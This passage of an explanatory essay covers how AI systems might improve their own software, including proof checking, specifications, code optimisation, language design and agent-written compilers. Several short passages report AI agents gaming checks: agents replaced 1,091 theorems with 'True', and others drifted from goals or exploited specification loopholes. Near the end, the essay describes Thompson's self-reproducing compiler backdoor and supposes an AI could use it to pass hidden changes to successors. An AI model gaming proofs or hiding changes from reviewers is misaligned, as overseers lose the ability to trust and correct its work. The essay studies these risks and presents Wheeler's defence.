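No checker can decide, for every program, whether it sorts every list correctly, because such a checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. To find out whether a program *P* stops on an input *x*, write a new program that takes a list, runs *P* on *x*, throws away the result and then sorts the list. The new program sorts every list correctly if and only if *P* stops on *x*, so the checker would also decide whether *P* stops on *x*.

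Strictly, both theorems concern machines with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so in principle a checker could follow a program until it either stopped or returned to an earlier state. This is infeasible in practice because even one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states. The theorems would also limit a superintelligence running on computers, since it would itself be an algorithm, and there would be programs whose behaviour it could not predict.

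But a checker doesn't have to work for every program, because whoever writes a program can choose one that is easy to reason about. The corrected sorting routine clearly stops, because it handles each number once and searches a finite list each time. If an AI can't prove its program correct, it can write a clearer one. A checker can also return "don't know". An AI that ran only programs with a finished proof would reject some good programs, but it would never accept a bad one as long as the specification and the checker were sound.

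Checking a finished proof is mechanical and always ends, but searching for one may not end, because some true statements have no proof in a given formal system. EasyProver failed to settle 943 statements in half an hour, but this doesn't show that they are impossible to settle. A superintelligence would probably settle many of them, and it could avoid many of the rest by writing different code.

### What a proof leaves to trust

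A proof is only as reliable as the software that checks it and the software that runs the program. The blog kirancodes.me describes a test in which a Claude agent ran the verified zlib more than 105 million times on generated inputs. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, which the proofs did not cover and which every Lean program needs as supporting software.

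The checker can also be wrong. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a tiny bogus proof that Lean marked as checked because of a bug, which its developers have since fixed. De Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) reports that AI agents are very good at finding such flaws. Under heavy human supervision, Claude wrote a new kernel and proved that it cannot accept a proof of a contradiction. The old kernel checked this proof, which also assumes that a version of set theory is consistent. Since the compiler might still introduce an error, the developers made a second version in Rust with AI's help. A false proof would now have to pass two kernels built with different compilers. More such work, by people or by AI, can reduce the risk further.

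### Does the specification match the intention?

A proof shows that a program meets its specification, but someone still has to decide whether the specification captures what they wanted, which is harder. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that, as proofs become easier to produce, this decision has become the bottleneck, along with choosing the right model and assumptions.

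Some programs count as verified with almost no specification. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, had Claude Opus 4.7 write small programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, using a method from earlier research. On one benchmark, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs contained no statement about what the output should be, and only 1.9% referred to a separate specification. The verifier had checked that the programs were well formed and would finish, but not that their answers were right. The programs probably lacked statements about the output because the example in the prompt had none.

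Requiring a specification did not fully solve the problem. In the team's own system, every part of a program had to refer to a separate specification, yet 11.5% of the fully verified programs on one benchmark and 14.8% on another failed hidden tests. Errors in translation or in the tests could explain some of these failures, but weak specifications are an obvious possible cause. In one of the paper's examples, a routine has to return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result is not negative, so a program that always returns 0 meets it.

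If a specification requires too much, people usually discover the mistake eventually, because they can't prove it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) shows a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A specification that requires too little is more dangerous, because the proof succeeds and nothing seems wrong.

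Even experts miss such gaps. Lahiri describes a specification that expert reviewers had labelled "strong", for a program that finds the elements two lists share. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, but did not require the result to include every shared element, so an empty list always met it. An automated method found the gap by altering a correct output and checking whether the specification rejected the altered version. For the sorting routine, deleting a 2 from the correct output 1, 2, 2 would give 1, 2. A specification that requires only ascending order would accept this wrong output, which shows that it is too weak.

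This method needs a correct output, and sometimes only the user knows what that is. Lahiri gives the example of a request to "remove duplicates". For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, a typical model's program returns 1, 2, 3, 4, but the user may have wanted to drop every number that occurs more than once, leaving 1, 3, 4. The system TiCoder looks for inputs on which its candidate programs give different outputs and asks the user which output is right. In a small study, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly about twice as often when they used TiCoder.

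A superintelligence could ask better questions than TiCoder and would often guess the answers. It could also explain a long specification to the people who depend on it. They may need the help. The AI-written Lean statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a major theorem in algebra, rests on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate ones. But however intelligent the system is, it can't work out what people have decided if they haven't decided yet. De Moura gives the examples of a voting system and a medical device, where "correct" depends on values that people may disagree about.

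The problem is much smaller for some of the software an AI system runs on. De Moura points out that a slow but obviously correct program can serve as the specification for a fast one. An AI that rewrote a chip operation could prove that the new code always gives the same result as the old, so it would not have to describe the right answer from scratch.

No such shortcut exists for most of what a neural network has learned. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark conjectures that more intelligent systems will be able to extract more of their own knowledge and turn it into provably safe code. This might work well for arithmetic or route planning, where people can state what a right answer is. It is much harder to see how it would work for recognising a cat in a photograph, since nobody has managed to define a cat in terms of pixels.

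## Making programs faster, and the limits on speed

An AI that can prove two programs equivalent could replace a slow program with a fast one without risking new errors, but first it has to find the fast one. It can look for a better algorithm, adapt the code to the hardware, or cut unnecessary work.

Choosing a better algorithm means changing the method a program uses. The corrected sorting routine searches its new list from the start for every number it inserts. For a million numbers in random order, that takes about 250 billion comparisons. Merge sort, which sorts the two halves of a list separately and then merges them, needs at most 19 million, about 13,000 times fewer. For a billion numbers, merge sort needs more than 8 million times fewer comparisons.

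Adapting code to the hardware keeps the same method but performs the steps in an order or form that the chip handles faster. The chip's top speed limits the gain. Cutting out work means skipping repeated or unnecessary steps, as the slow coding agent did when it ran only the tests that its fix could affect.

### From six hours to 0.39 seconds

Leiserson's MIT lecture *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication* (2018) shows how much time ordinary code can waste. The task is to multiply two matrices (square grids of numbers), each with 4,096 rows and columns. Neural networks spend most of their time on matrix multiplication.

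| Version | Running time | Gain from this step |
|---|---|---|
| Simple program in Python | 21,042 seconds | |
| Same program in Java | 2,387 seconds | 8.8 times |
| Same program in C | 1,156 seconds | 2.1 times |
| Reordered loops | 178 seconds | 6.5 times |
| Compiler's optimisation switched on | 55 seconds | 3.3 times |
| All 18 processor cores | 3.04 seconds | 18 times |
| Blocks of data that fit the fast memory | 1.30 seconds | 2.3 times |
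| Instructions that handle several numbers at once | 0.70 seconds | 1.9 times |
| The same kind of instructions, chosen by hand, and other tuning | 0.39 seconds | 1.8 times |

The last version is 53,292 times as fast as the first, although both do the same 137 billion additions and multiplications. Switching from Python to C removes work, because Python has to interpret each statement every time it runs. Most of the other gains come from fitting the program better to the hardware.

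Reordering the loops is the most surprising of these steps, because it changes only the order of the arithmetic. The computer stores a matrix row by row and fetches eight neighbouring numbers at a time. The first loop order ran down the columns of one matrix, so it used one number from each batch and then usually had to fetch another batch. The new order runs along the rows and uses all eight. On Leiserson's machine, fetching data from main memory took 50 nanoseconds, compared with 2 nanoseconds from the nearest cache, a small memory that holds recently used data.

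The final version reaches 42% of the machine's theoretical peak, so even a superintelligence could run the same arithmetic at most 2.4 times faster on that machine. Leiserson warns students not to expect most programs to speed up as much as this one did.

Still, a lot of software has never been optimized for speed. For decades, chips improved so quickly that programmers could put ease of writing ahead of speed (MIT Lincoln Laboratory, 2020). Now that transistors can't shrink much further, *There's plenty of room at the Top* (Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues, 2020) argues that better software, algorithms and hardware architecture are the most promising ways to keep making computers faster.

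### Superoptimisation

A compiler speeds up code by applying rules that its programmers chose. A superoptimiser instead searches for the best program that gives the same results. Massalin's 1987 paper *Superoptimizer* introduced the idea with a system that tried every sequence of one machine instruction, then of two, and so on.

One of its tasks was the signum function, which returns 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. The compiler used nine instructions, and a clever programmer could manage with six. The search found four. They rely on the carry flag, a single bit that the processor sets as a side effect of arithmetic:

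1. Double the input. The carry becomes 1 if the input was negative, and 0 otherwise.
2. Subtract a second number from itself, and subtract the carry too. This leaves −1 if the input was negative, and 0 otherwise.
3. Negate the doubled input, again subtracting the carry. The new carry is 1 unless the input was zero.
4. Double the second number and add the carry. A negative input gives −2 + 1 = −1, zero gives 0 + 0 = 0, and a positive input gives 0 + 1 = 1.

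Massalin made the search practical by first running each candidate on a few inputs, which quickly ruled out nearly all wrong programs. This raised the speed from about 40 candidates a second to 50,000. Even so, finding a program of 12 instructions took several hours. If each extra instruction multiplies the number of candidates by ten, a computer a million times faster can search only for programs six instructions longer in the same time. To find much longer programs, a system has to make better guesses about which candidates to try.

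*Stochastic Superoptimization* (Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken, 2012) describes STOKE, a system that searches for faster programs by making random changes instead of trying every possible program. STOKE gives each version a score *c*, which combines its errors with its estimated running time, and lower scores are better. It counts errors by the number of wrong bits in the output, so a nearly correct program scores better than one that is mostly wrong. STOKE always accepts a change that lowers the score. It accepts one that raises the score from *c* to *c′* with probability *e*^(−*β*(*c′* − *c*)), where *β* is a constant, and a larger *β* makes it accept fewer such changes. Accepting some changes that raise the score lets the search escape from programs that no single edit would improve. A slower verifier then checks that the best candidates match the original program on every input.

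STOKE's code for a multiplication routine from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, ran 1.6 times as fast as a leading compiler's code and slightly faster than an expert's handwritten version. The compiler had used four multiplications where one special instruction was enough. However, STOKE handled only code without loops, and it made random edits without using any knowledge of programming.

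### AlphaTensor, AlphaDev and AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind first used reinforcement learning to guide such searches. AlphaTensor (2022) looked for ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. The entries can themselves be matrices, so using his method twice multiplies two 4×4 matrices with 49 multiplications instead of 64. AlphaTensor found a method that needs 47, but it works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.

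AlphaDev (2023) built sorting routines one machine instruction at a time. Its routines made sorting in a standard C++ library up to 70% faster on short lists but only about 1.7% faster on lists of more than 250,000 items.

Both systems worked on narrow tasks. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a more general system, in which language models propose the changes. It works like this:

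1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator that runs any version and returns one or more scores.
2. The system picks a program from its database, along with other good ones for inspiration, and puts them in a prompt with their scores.
3. A language model proposes an edit, in the form of old lines and the new lines that should replace them.
4. The evaluator runs the edited program, starting with easy tests so that it wastes little time on bad ideas.
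5. The system stores the result. Good programs are more likely to become the starting point for later edits, but the database also keeps some that work differently, so that the search doesn't settle on one approach too early.

The loop then repeats. A fast Gemini model supplies many ideas, and a stronger one supplies fewer, better ones. Novikov and colleagues got worse results when they used only a small model, or when they removed the evolution and gave the model the same starting program each time.

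AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. It did this by improving a program that searches for such methods, over a chain of 15 edits. Other methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, but they don't work when the entries are themselves matrices, so they can't be applied repeatedly to multiply larger matrices.

Saving one multiplication in 49 is a gain of only 2%. For Leiserson's matrices, a program could apply the method six times over, because 4^6 = 4,096, and save about 12% of the multiplications that Strassen's method needs. But the original version used complex numbers, and multiplying two of them takes several ordinary multiplications. A month later, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) removed this drawback. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026), in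 *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices*, then reduced the rounding errors. By September 2026, the method needed 204 operations besides its 48 multiplications, according to *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026). That paper does not claim that the method runs faster on a real computer.

AlphaEvolve's practical gains came from fitting code to hardware. It changed how one kernel used to train Gemini splits large matrices into blocks, which made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The search took days. Engineers had needed months, according to Novikov and colleagues, or weeks, according to Google DeepMind (2025). AlphaEvolve also sped up an attention kernel by 32%. It found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources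 on average.

Some later gains were larger. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models. The software company Schrödinger made its models of forces between atoms about four times as fast, in both training and use. These companies' code may have had more room for improvement than Google's most heavily used kernels. Google also built one of AlphaEvolve's circuit designs into its next generation of AI chips.

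Other developers can now run similar searches. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

All these systems need an evaluator, and writing a good one can take longer than the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and scores that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Often they realized what they had left out only when they saw the results. A superintelligence could probably foresee more of these gaps, but it would still want to measure some things, such as how fast a kernel runs on a particular chip.

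### Why 52 times is not 52 times

Claude Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speedup in April 2026 on a test that Anthropic repeats with every model it releases. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speedup, less than the 4-fold speedup that a skilled researcher reaches in four to eight hours.

The size of the multiple depends heavily on how slow the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speedup of real training. In Leiserson's example, the final program is 53,292 times faster than the Python version but only 1.8 times faster than the version just before it.

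The comparison between models is more informative because they all started from the same code. It shows that the models improved rapidly in less than a year. The comparison with people is less complete, since a researcher with several weeks might make the code well over 4 times faster.

Gains are smaller when the starting code is already good. Schmid's *Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an experiment in which Karpathy had an agent improve the training of a small language model. The agent proposed a change, trained the model for a few minutes and kept the change only if the loss fell. In about 700 trials, it found about 20 changes that also worked in the full program. Together they cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

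### Amdahl's law

Making one part of a job faster doesn't speed up the rest. Suppose a job takes 100 minutes, and an AI makes the part that takes 90 minutes run 100 times as fast. That part now takes 0.9 minutes, but the rest still takes 10, so the whole job takes 10.9 minutes and is about 9 times as fast as before.

Amdahl's law gives the general formula. If a fraction *p* of the original time becomes *s* times as fast, the whole job becomes

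1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times as fast. With *p* = 0.9 and *s* = 100, this is 1/0.109, or about 9.2. Even if *s* were infinite, the answer would be only 10.

The formula also explains why AlphaEvolve's 23% kernel speedup cut Gemini's training time by only 1%. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast takes about 19% less time. If that saving was 1% of Gemini's training time, the kernel must have taken up about 5% of the total. A superintelligence that reduced the kernel's running time to zero would have saved only that 5%.

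An AI could then work on whatever part is now slowest. In the 100-minute job, the untouched part takes 10 of the remaining 10.9 minutes. Making it twice as fast would save 5 minutes, while another 100-fold speedup of the first part would save less than one. So Amdahl's law is a strong limit only if some part of the job is hard to speed up. At Anthropic, human code review became the slow part once Claude was writing most of the code. A superintelligence might do that review itself, but it would still have to wait for experiments and new chips. Similar bottlenecks affect how quickly AI research as a whole can speed up.

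### What mathematics rules out

For some tasks, mathematicians have proved that no program can beat a certain speed. The classic example is sorting a list by comparing two items at a time. A list of *n* different numbers can start in *n*! different orders, where *n*! means 1 × 2 × … × *n*, and the program has to tell them all apart. Each comparison has two possible results, so *k* comparisons can distinguish at most 2^*k* orders, and the program needs 2^*k* ≥ *n*!. For a million numbers, *k* must be at least 18.49 million in the worst case. Merge sort never needs more than 18.95 million, so a superintelligence could reduce its worst-case number of comparisons by at most 2.5%.

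But a lower bound covers only the methods it describes. A program that sorts whole numbers by their digits never compares two of them, so the bound for sorting by comparison does not apply to it. For many other tasks, the known bounds are too weak to show how much room is left. Novikov and colleagues note that nobody knew the smallest number of multiplications needed even for 3×3 matrices, where AlphaEvolve only matched the existing record of 23. Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024) calls the gains of recent decades in matrix multiplication fairly modest, but slow progress does not prove that a limit is near.

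If finding the best answer takes too long, a program can look for one that is nearly as good, though this has limits too. Suppose an administrator wants to watch every link in a computer network by putting monitors on as few machines as possible, with a monitor on at least one end of each link. Finding the minimum is NP-hard, which means a fast method for it would also solve a huge class of other difficult problems. Most researchers believe no such method exists.

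A simple method picks any unwatched link, puts monitors on both its ends, and repeats. The links it picks have no machines in common, so every solution needs a separate monitor for each of them. The method therefore uses at most twice the minimum number of monitors.

In 2008, Subhash Khot and Oded Regev showed that if the Unique Games Conjecture is true, guaranteeing any factor below 2, even 1.99, is also NP-hard. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each rule links two unknowns, so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. According to the conjecture, it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles where nearly all the rules can be satisfied together from puzzles where hardly any can. OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the conjecture in October 2026, with a version for the proof assistant Lean, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes in *The Mathocalypse*. The simple method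 is therefore essentially the best possible, unless fast methods exist for all the other problems too.

These results concern guarantees that hold for every input. A superintelligence might still do much better on the networks that people actually build. Assigning jobs to machines is also NP-hard in general, yet AlphaEvolve improved on Google's rule because it needed to handle only Google's typical jobs. AI can help find limits as well as faster programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports that researchers used AlphaEvolve to prove new hardness results for two other problems, including a version of the travelling salesman problem.

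Blum's speedup theorem, from 1967, shows that some problems have no fastest program, which seems to mean that their solutions can be sped up without limit. For one such problem, every program *A* has a faster alternative *B* such that 2^*T_B*(*x*) ≤ *T_A*(*x*) for all but finitely many inputs *x*, where *T* is the running time. If *A* takes a million steps on such an input, *B* takes at most 19. The theorem applies to *B* as well, so there is another program that is faster than *B* in the same way.

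This result does not give an AI an endless supply of improvements. Blum constructed these problems for the proof, and they are unlike practical tasks such as sorting or training a network. The speedup may not apply to any input short enough to use in practice. Blum also showed that, for sufficiently large speedups, no algorithm can always turn the slower program into the faster one.

### Memory and energy

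Programs also have to move data, and for language models this often takes longer than the arithmetic. Suppose a model uses 49 billion weights for each token, like the larger DeepSeek-V4, and stores each one in half a byte. It then has to read 24.5 gigabytes per token. Reading that much from memory at 3 terabytes a second takes about 8 milliseconds, so the model can't generate more than about 120 tokens a second for a single user, however fast the processor is.

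Engineers can get around this limit by spreading the weights over more chips and reading from all of them at once, or by serving many users together so that each reading of the weights produces a token for every user. They can also train a model that needs fewer weights. A superintelligence could do all of this better, but its programs would still have to move whatever data they needed.

Physics sets a much more distant limit on how little energy computing can use. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit must release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. An Nvidia H100 chip draws about 700 watts and can do roughly 10^15 low-precision operations a second, so each operation uses about 7 × 10^−13 joules, more than 200 million times Landauer's minimum for one bit.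 An operation erases many bits, so the real gap is smaller, but still enormous. In principle, a computer could go below the minimum by using reversible operations, which erase nothing. Getting closer to Landauer's minimum would take new hardware, because software cannot change how much energy a transistor uses.

### Why most speedups happen only once

A program contains a limited amount of waste, and an optimiser can remove it only once. After the final step in Leiserson's example, no further change to the code could make the same arithmetic three times faster on that machine. A programmer can also switch from a slow sorting algorithm to merge sort only once, although the benefit grows with the length of the list. *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* predicts that gains from software and algorithms will be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic", with diminishing returns.

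New chips and network designs create new room for speedups, because code that runs well on one chip may run poorly on the next. An AI that tuned kernels in days would lose less time after each change. But these gains would come only as often as new chips and designs did, and some would only regain the efficiency the code had on the previous chip.

Faster code can also lead to further improvement if it helps produce a better optimiser. AlphaEvolve has such a loop. It runs on Gemini models and has sped up Gemini's training, and Novikov and colleagues found that it works better with stronger models. The feedback from that kernel is weak so far, since a 1% saving shortens a 100-day training run by only one day.

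## Designing programming languages and compilers

An AI that improves its own software could also change the language it writes in and the compiler that turns its programs into machine code. A programming language gives names to useful operations, so a programmer can write "sort this list" without spelling out merge sort every time. It can also rule out whole classes of error. For example, many languages give each value a type, such as number or text, and their compilers reject a program that multiplies a number by text. A language also lets people read and correct one another's work.

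If only machines wrote and read code, there would seem to be little point in making it readable for people. ploeh blog's *Which programming language is best suited for LLM-based generation?* (2026) describes a growing view that language models might as well generate machine code directly.

But machines benefit from names too. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave agents 80 small problems to solve in Brainfuck, a deliberately awkward language whose eight instructions mostly move along a row of memory cells and change the numbers in them. The best agents wrote Python programs that generated the Brainfuck code, with names for the memory cells and reusable functions for arithmetic. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 64 problems this way, but only 27 when the researchers made it write Brainfuck directly. GPT-5.4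 fell from 79 to 29. A superintelligence could keep track of far more memory cells, but names and reusable functions would still save it effort.

Code also needs to be readable by other machines. Ustynov (2026) points out in *Beyond Human-Readable* that current agents start every session knowing nothing about the code base. A successor would have the same problem with its predecessor's code unless its training had covered that code.

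### Languages for machines

A programming language designed for AI models could require more of the programmer than people would tolerate. In Alasdair Allan's language Vera, every function must state what it requires of its inputs, what it guarantees about its output and which outside effects it has, such as network access. A solver tries to prove these conditions, and the compiler turns any that the solver can't decide into run-time checks. Error messages include the corrected code. Willison (2026) describes NanoLang, a small language that is designed for models and makes tests mandatory. Willison resisted explicit types for more than 25 years because they slowed him down, but he finds them much more attractive now that an agent writes the code.

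*From LLMs to Agents in Programming*, a January 2026 study, found that giving models access to a compiler raised the share of their programs that compiled by 5 to 79 percentage points, depending on the model. A program that compiles can still be wrong, but when the researchers checked three problems by hand, they counted 14 incorrect solutions with the compiler and 26 without.

Dense notation has less support. Ustynov gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same 200 log entries from an online shop in plain English and in an abbreviated form. The abbreviations shortened the file by 17%, but the model used 67% more tokens over the whole session because it had to work out what they meant. It answered all five questions correctly with both versions. The test covered one model reading logs, not code, but it suggests that good names save work for machines as well as people. Vera takes the opposite approach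 and has no variable names, because models often choose misleading names or lose track of them. A program instead refers to the most recent whole number as `@Int.0` and the one before it as `@Int.1`.

On Vera's own benchmark of 50 problems, five of six models did better in Python. Claude Opus 4 scored 88% in Vera and 96% in Python. Kimi K2.5 was the exception, with 100% in Vera and 86% in Python. These are single runs of models that are now old, and the benchmark can't separate the effect of removing names from that of the other features. Still, the scores are high for a language that the models can hardly have seen in training.

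A model's familiarity with a language seems to matter a great deal. Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026), in *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, gave five models the same 100 problems to solve in four languages. Accuracy was mostly similar across languages, but the models needed 1.28 to 1.69 times as many tokens in OCaml, a less common language with strict types, as in Python. Agents often wrote OCaml that did not compile and had to repair it. Longer programs do not explain the difference. Endoh, in *Which Programming Language Is Best for Claude Code?*, had Claude write a miniature version of the tool Git 20 times in each of 13 languages. The OCaml programs were slightly shorter than the Python ones but cost about 50% more to produce. Endoh, who helps develop Ruby, accepts that strict types might be worthwhile in larger projects.

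Models can fail completely at writing code in very rare languages. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested models on FORM, a language for symbolic algebra. On a set of 100 tasks, none of the models wrote a valid program when they were given no documentation.

More intelligence would remove much of this disadvantage. *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (2026) reports that agents learned Cangjie, a new language, better by reading its documentation and trying out code than models did through fine-tuning. People also keep using old languages for their libraries of ready-made code, but agents can translate those libraries into a new language. *A Language For Agents* describes an agent that rewrote an Ethernet driver in JavaScript because this was easier than connecting to an existing one. A superintelligence could also write as much training text in its new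 language as its successors needed.

If people could no longer inspect a superintelligent AI's code, the AI could not easily make up for that loss. It might supply a readable translation, but people would then have to trust the translator.

### Library learning

An AI can also extend a language by naming patterns that recur in the programs it writes. Suppose a robot can follow two instructions, F (take a step forward) and R (turn right), and an AI has to write programs that make it walk along given paths. To turn left, the robot has to turn right three times. The AI notices that RRR appears in many of its programs and names it L. It then finds that the program for every staircase-shaped path repeats FLFR, and names that Z. The table shows how each new name affects the search for a program that walks a path with ten stairs.

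| Instructions | Program for ten stairs | Length | Programs of that length |
|---|---|---|---|
| F, R | FRRRFR, ten times | 60 | 2^60, about 10^18 |
| F, R, L | FLFR, ten times | 40 | 3^40, about 10^19 |
| F, R, L, Z | Z, ten times | 10 | 4^10, about 10^6 |

A computer trying a million programs a second would need about 36,000 years to go through all the programs of length 60, but only a second for those of length 10. But adding L alone makes the search ten times longer, even though the program is a third shorter, because the computer has three choices at every step instead of two. A new word speeds up the search only if it saves enough steps to make up for the extra choice at each one.

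Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, built a system that does this automatically. It repeats three phases:

1. It searches for programs that solve its tasks, and a neural network suggests which instructions are likely to help.
2. It looks for fragments that its solutions share, rewriting the programs to expose similarities that are not obvious. It adds the fragments that most reduce the combined length of the library and the solutions, so a word that it would seldom use isn't worth adding.
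3. It trains the network on its solutions and on random programs made from the library. The network then narrows down the choices at each step, which offsets the cost of a larger vocabulary.

DreamCoder trained on 109 tasks with lists of numbers and built up a library of about 20 operations. After six rounds, it needed less than ten minutes of search to find a program that sorts a list with five function calls. The program takes the largest number, then the second largest, and so on, using an operation that DreamCoder had built from simpler ones it learned earlier. The same program needs 32 calls when written in the original instructions, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search for it would take more than 10^72 years.

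This is recursive self-improvement on a small scale, since each library helped DreamCoder find the programs it used to build the next one. But people chose the tasks, and the methods for searching and for extracting fragments stayed the same. Once DreamCoder had solved every task it could, it would have had nothing left to learn from.

A library can also pass skill from one system to another. Sharma and colleagues collected general-purpose helper code, mostly from Opus's Brainfuck sessions, and gave it to weaker models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 12 solved problems to 64, as many as Opus solved. With only written advice about the same strategy, it still solved 12. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved only from 4 to 7 with the library, so a model has to be fairly capable to benefit much.

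### Compilers that agents wrote

The developers of the machine-learning compiler TVM think that even an AI that can write fast machine code for any program needs a compiler, because otherwise agents would have to reinvent the same tools for every program (quoted in Barber, 2026, *Make this forward pass as fast as possible*). An improvement to a compiler also speeds up every program it later compiles.

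*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for the C language in two weeks. They had no internet access and used just under $20,000 worth of computing. Each copy ran in an endless loop, and none was in charge of the others. To claim a task, a copy wrote a text file into a shared folder so that no other copy would start on the same task. It then did the work, merged its changes with everyone else's and deleted the file. Some copies had special jobs, such as removing duplicate code.

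This worked well while there were hundreds of separate tests to pass. It stopped working when the agents tried to compile Linux, because all 16 ran into the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini solved this with a test program that compiled most of Linux's files with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the result failed, the fault had to involve the randomly selected files, so each agent could look for bugs in different files.

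The finished compiler had 100,000 lines of code. It could build a working Linux for three types of processor, as well as the game Doom, and passed 99% of most test suites. But the machine code it produced was slower than what GCC produced with all its optimisations switched off. It also relied on GCC to compile one part of the code that starts Linux on ordinary PCs, because its own version was over 60 kilobytes and the limit was 32. Towards the end, new features kept breaking old ones. Carlini had specified some of the design and spent most of his effort on the tests. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, was generally impressed, according to Willison, but thought that design and stewardship become more important as AI automates the coding.

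AI-written compilers don't always produce slow programs. In *I wrote a full optimizing compiler in a week with AI*, Biggar reports that Claude Code wrote every line of a compiler for the language Dark. Programs compiled with it took 3.89 times as long to run as equivalent Rust programs, close to OCaml's 3.31 times on the same benchmarks.

Agents have found it harder to improve a mature compiler. *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they could add small optimisations that human developers had recently added to LLVM. In one case, a program shifts the binary number 100 to the right by *x* places and keeps only the last digit. The answer is 1 only if *x* is 2, so the compiler can replace the calculation with a test of whether *x* equals 2. The human developer's rule also covered other kinds of shift and other numbers, while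 one agent's rule covered fewer cases. None of the agents matched the human developers on both correctness and usefulness.

Xu and colleagues published these results in July 2026. By November, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had reported a much more ambitious project in *CompCert4Lean*. One expert directed agents that translated the core of the verified compiler CompCert, about 149,000 lines, from Rocq into Lean in about six weeks. Only three of the expert's 1,071 messages gave technical direction. However, an early audit found that the agents had mistakenly replaced 1,091 theorems with the statement "True", which is trivial to prove, so those proofs would have succeeded without showing anything about the compiler.

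Wang and colleagues then gave GPT-6 Astra 24 hours to improve each version of the compiler while keeping its proof of correctness. Programs from the improved Lean version ran in 11.7% less time than those from the original CompCert, compared with 2.3% less for the improved Rocq version. The agent completed 106 variants in Lean that passed every proof, but only 40 in Rocq. Changing the language may therefore have made the next improvement easier to find, as recursive self-improvement requires. But Wang and colleagues ran the agent only once in each language, and the two versions also differed in other ways.

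Proving a compiler correct still takes human judgement. *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research*, by the investment firm Paradigm, describes part of a compiler for Solidity, a language for programs that run on blockchains. Agents wrote and verified it for about $150,000, and no person read or wrote any of the code. The compiler's output is almost three times as long as the standard Solidity compiler's. People still had to decide which changes to the specification were acceptable, because agents that decided this themselves tended to drift from the goal or exploit loopholes in it. The agents also spent days trying to prove one theorem until people suggested a stronger one that was easier to prove. Paradigm expected agents to manage without such help by the end of the year.

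### A compiler that compiles itself

Developers often write a language's compiler in that same language, but they first need a compiler written in another one. *Jasper rough cut* (Lavena, 2026) describes Jasper, a language that agents are building for about $1,400 a month. Its present compiler is written in the language Crystal, and Lavena wants to write a new one in Jasper. The Crystal version will have to compile the new compiler once. After that, the new compiler can compile its own source code, and the Crystal version will no longer be needed.

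This creates a problem of trust, which Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Suppose someone alters a compiler so that it adds a secret way in whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords. Anyone who reads the compiler's source code can find the alteration. But the attacker can add a second one that makes the compiler insert both alterations whenever it compiles itself, compile this version once, and then delete both from the source code. The source code is now clean, but the compiled compiler still inserts both alterations when it compiles that code into a new copy of itself.

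An AI that maintained its own compilers could pass a hidden change to its successors in this way, even if people and other AI systems checked every line of source code. A proof about the source code would not rule this out either. Despite its proofs, CompCert4Lean depends on the Lean compiler and on the C compiler that processes the Lean compiler's output.

David A. Wheeler's reply, which he published in 2005 and developed in his 2009 dissertation, is to bring in a second compiler that someone else built independently. It works like this:

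1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the independent compiler. The result is a new compiler whose machine code differs from the suspect's but which should behave in the same way.
2. Use this new compiler to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the result with the suspect compiler. If the suspect really came from compiling that source code with itself, the two files should be identical, byte for byte.

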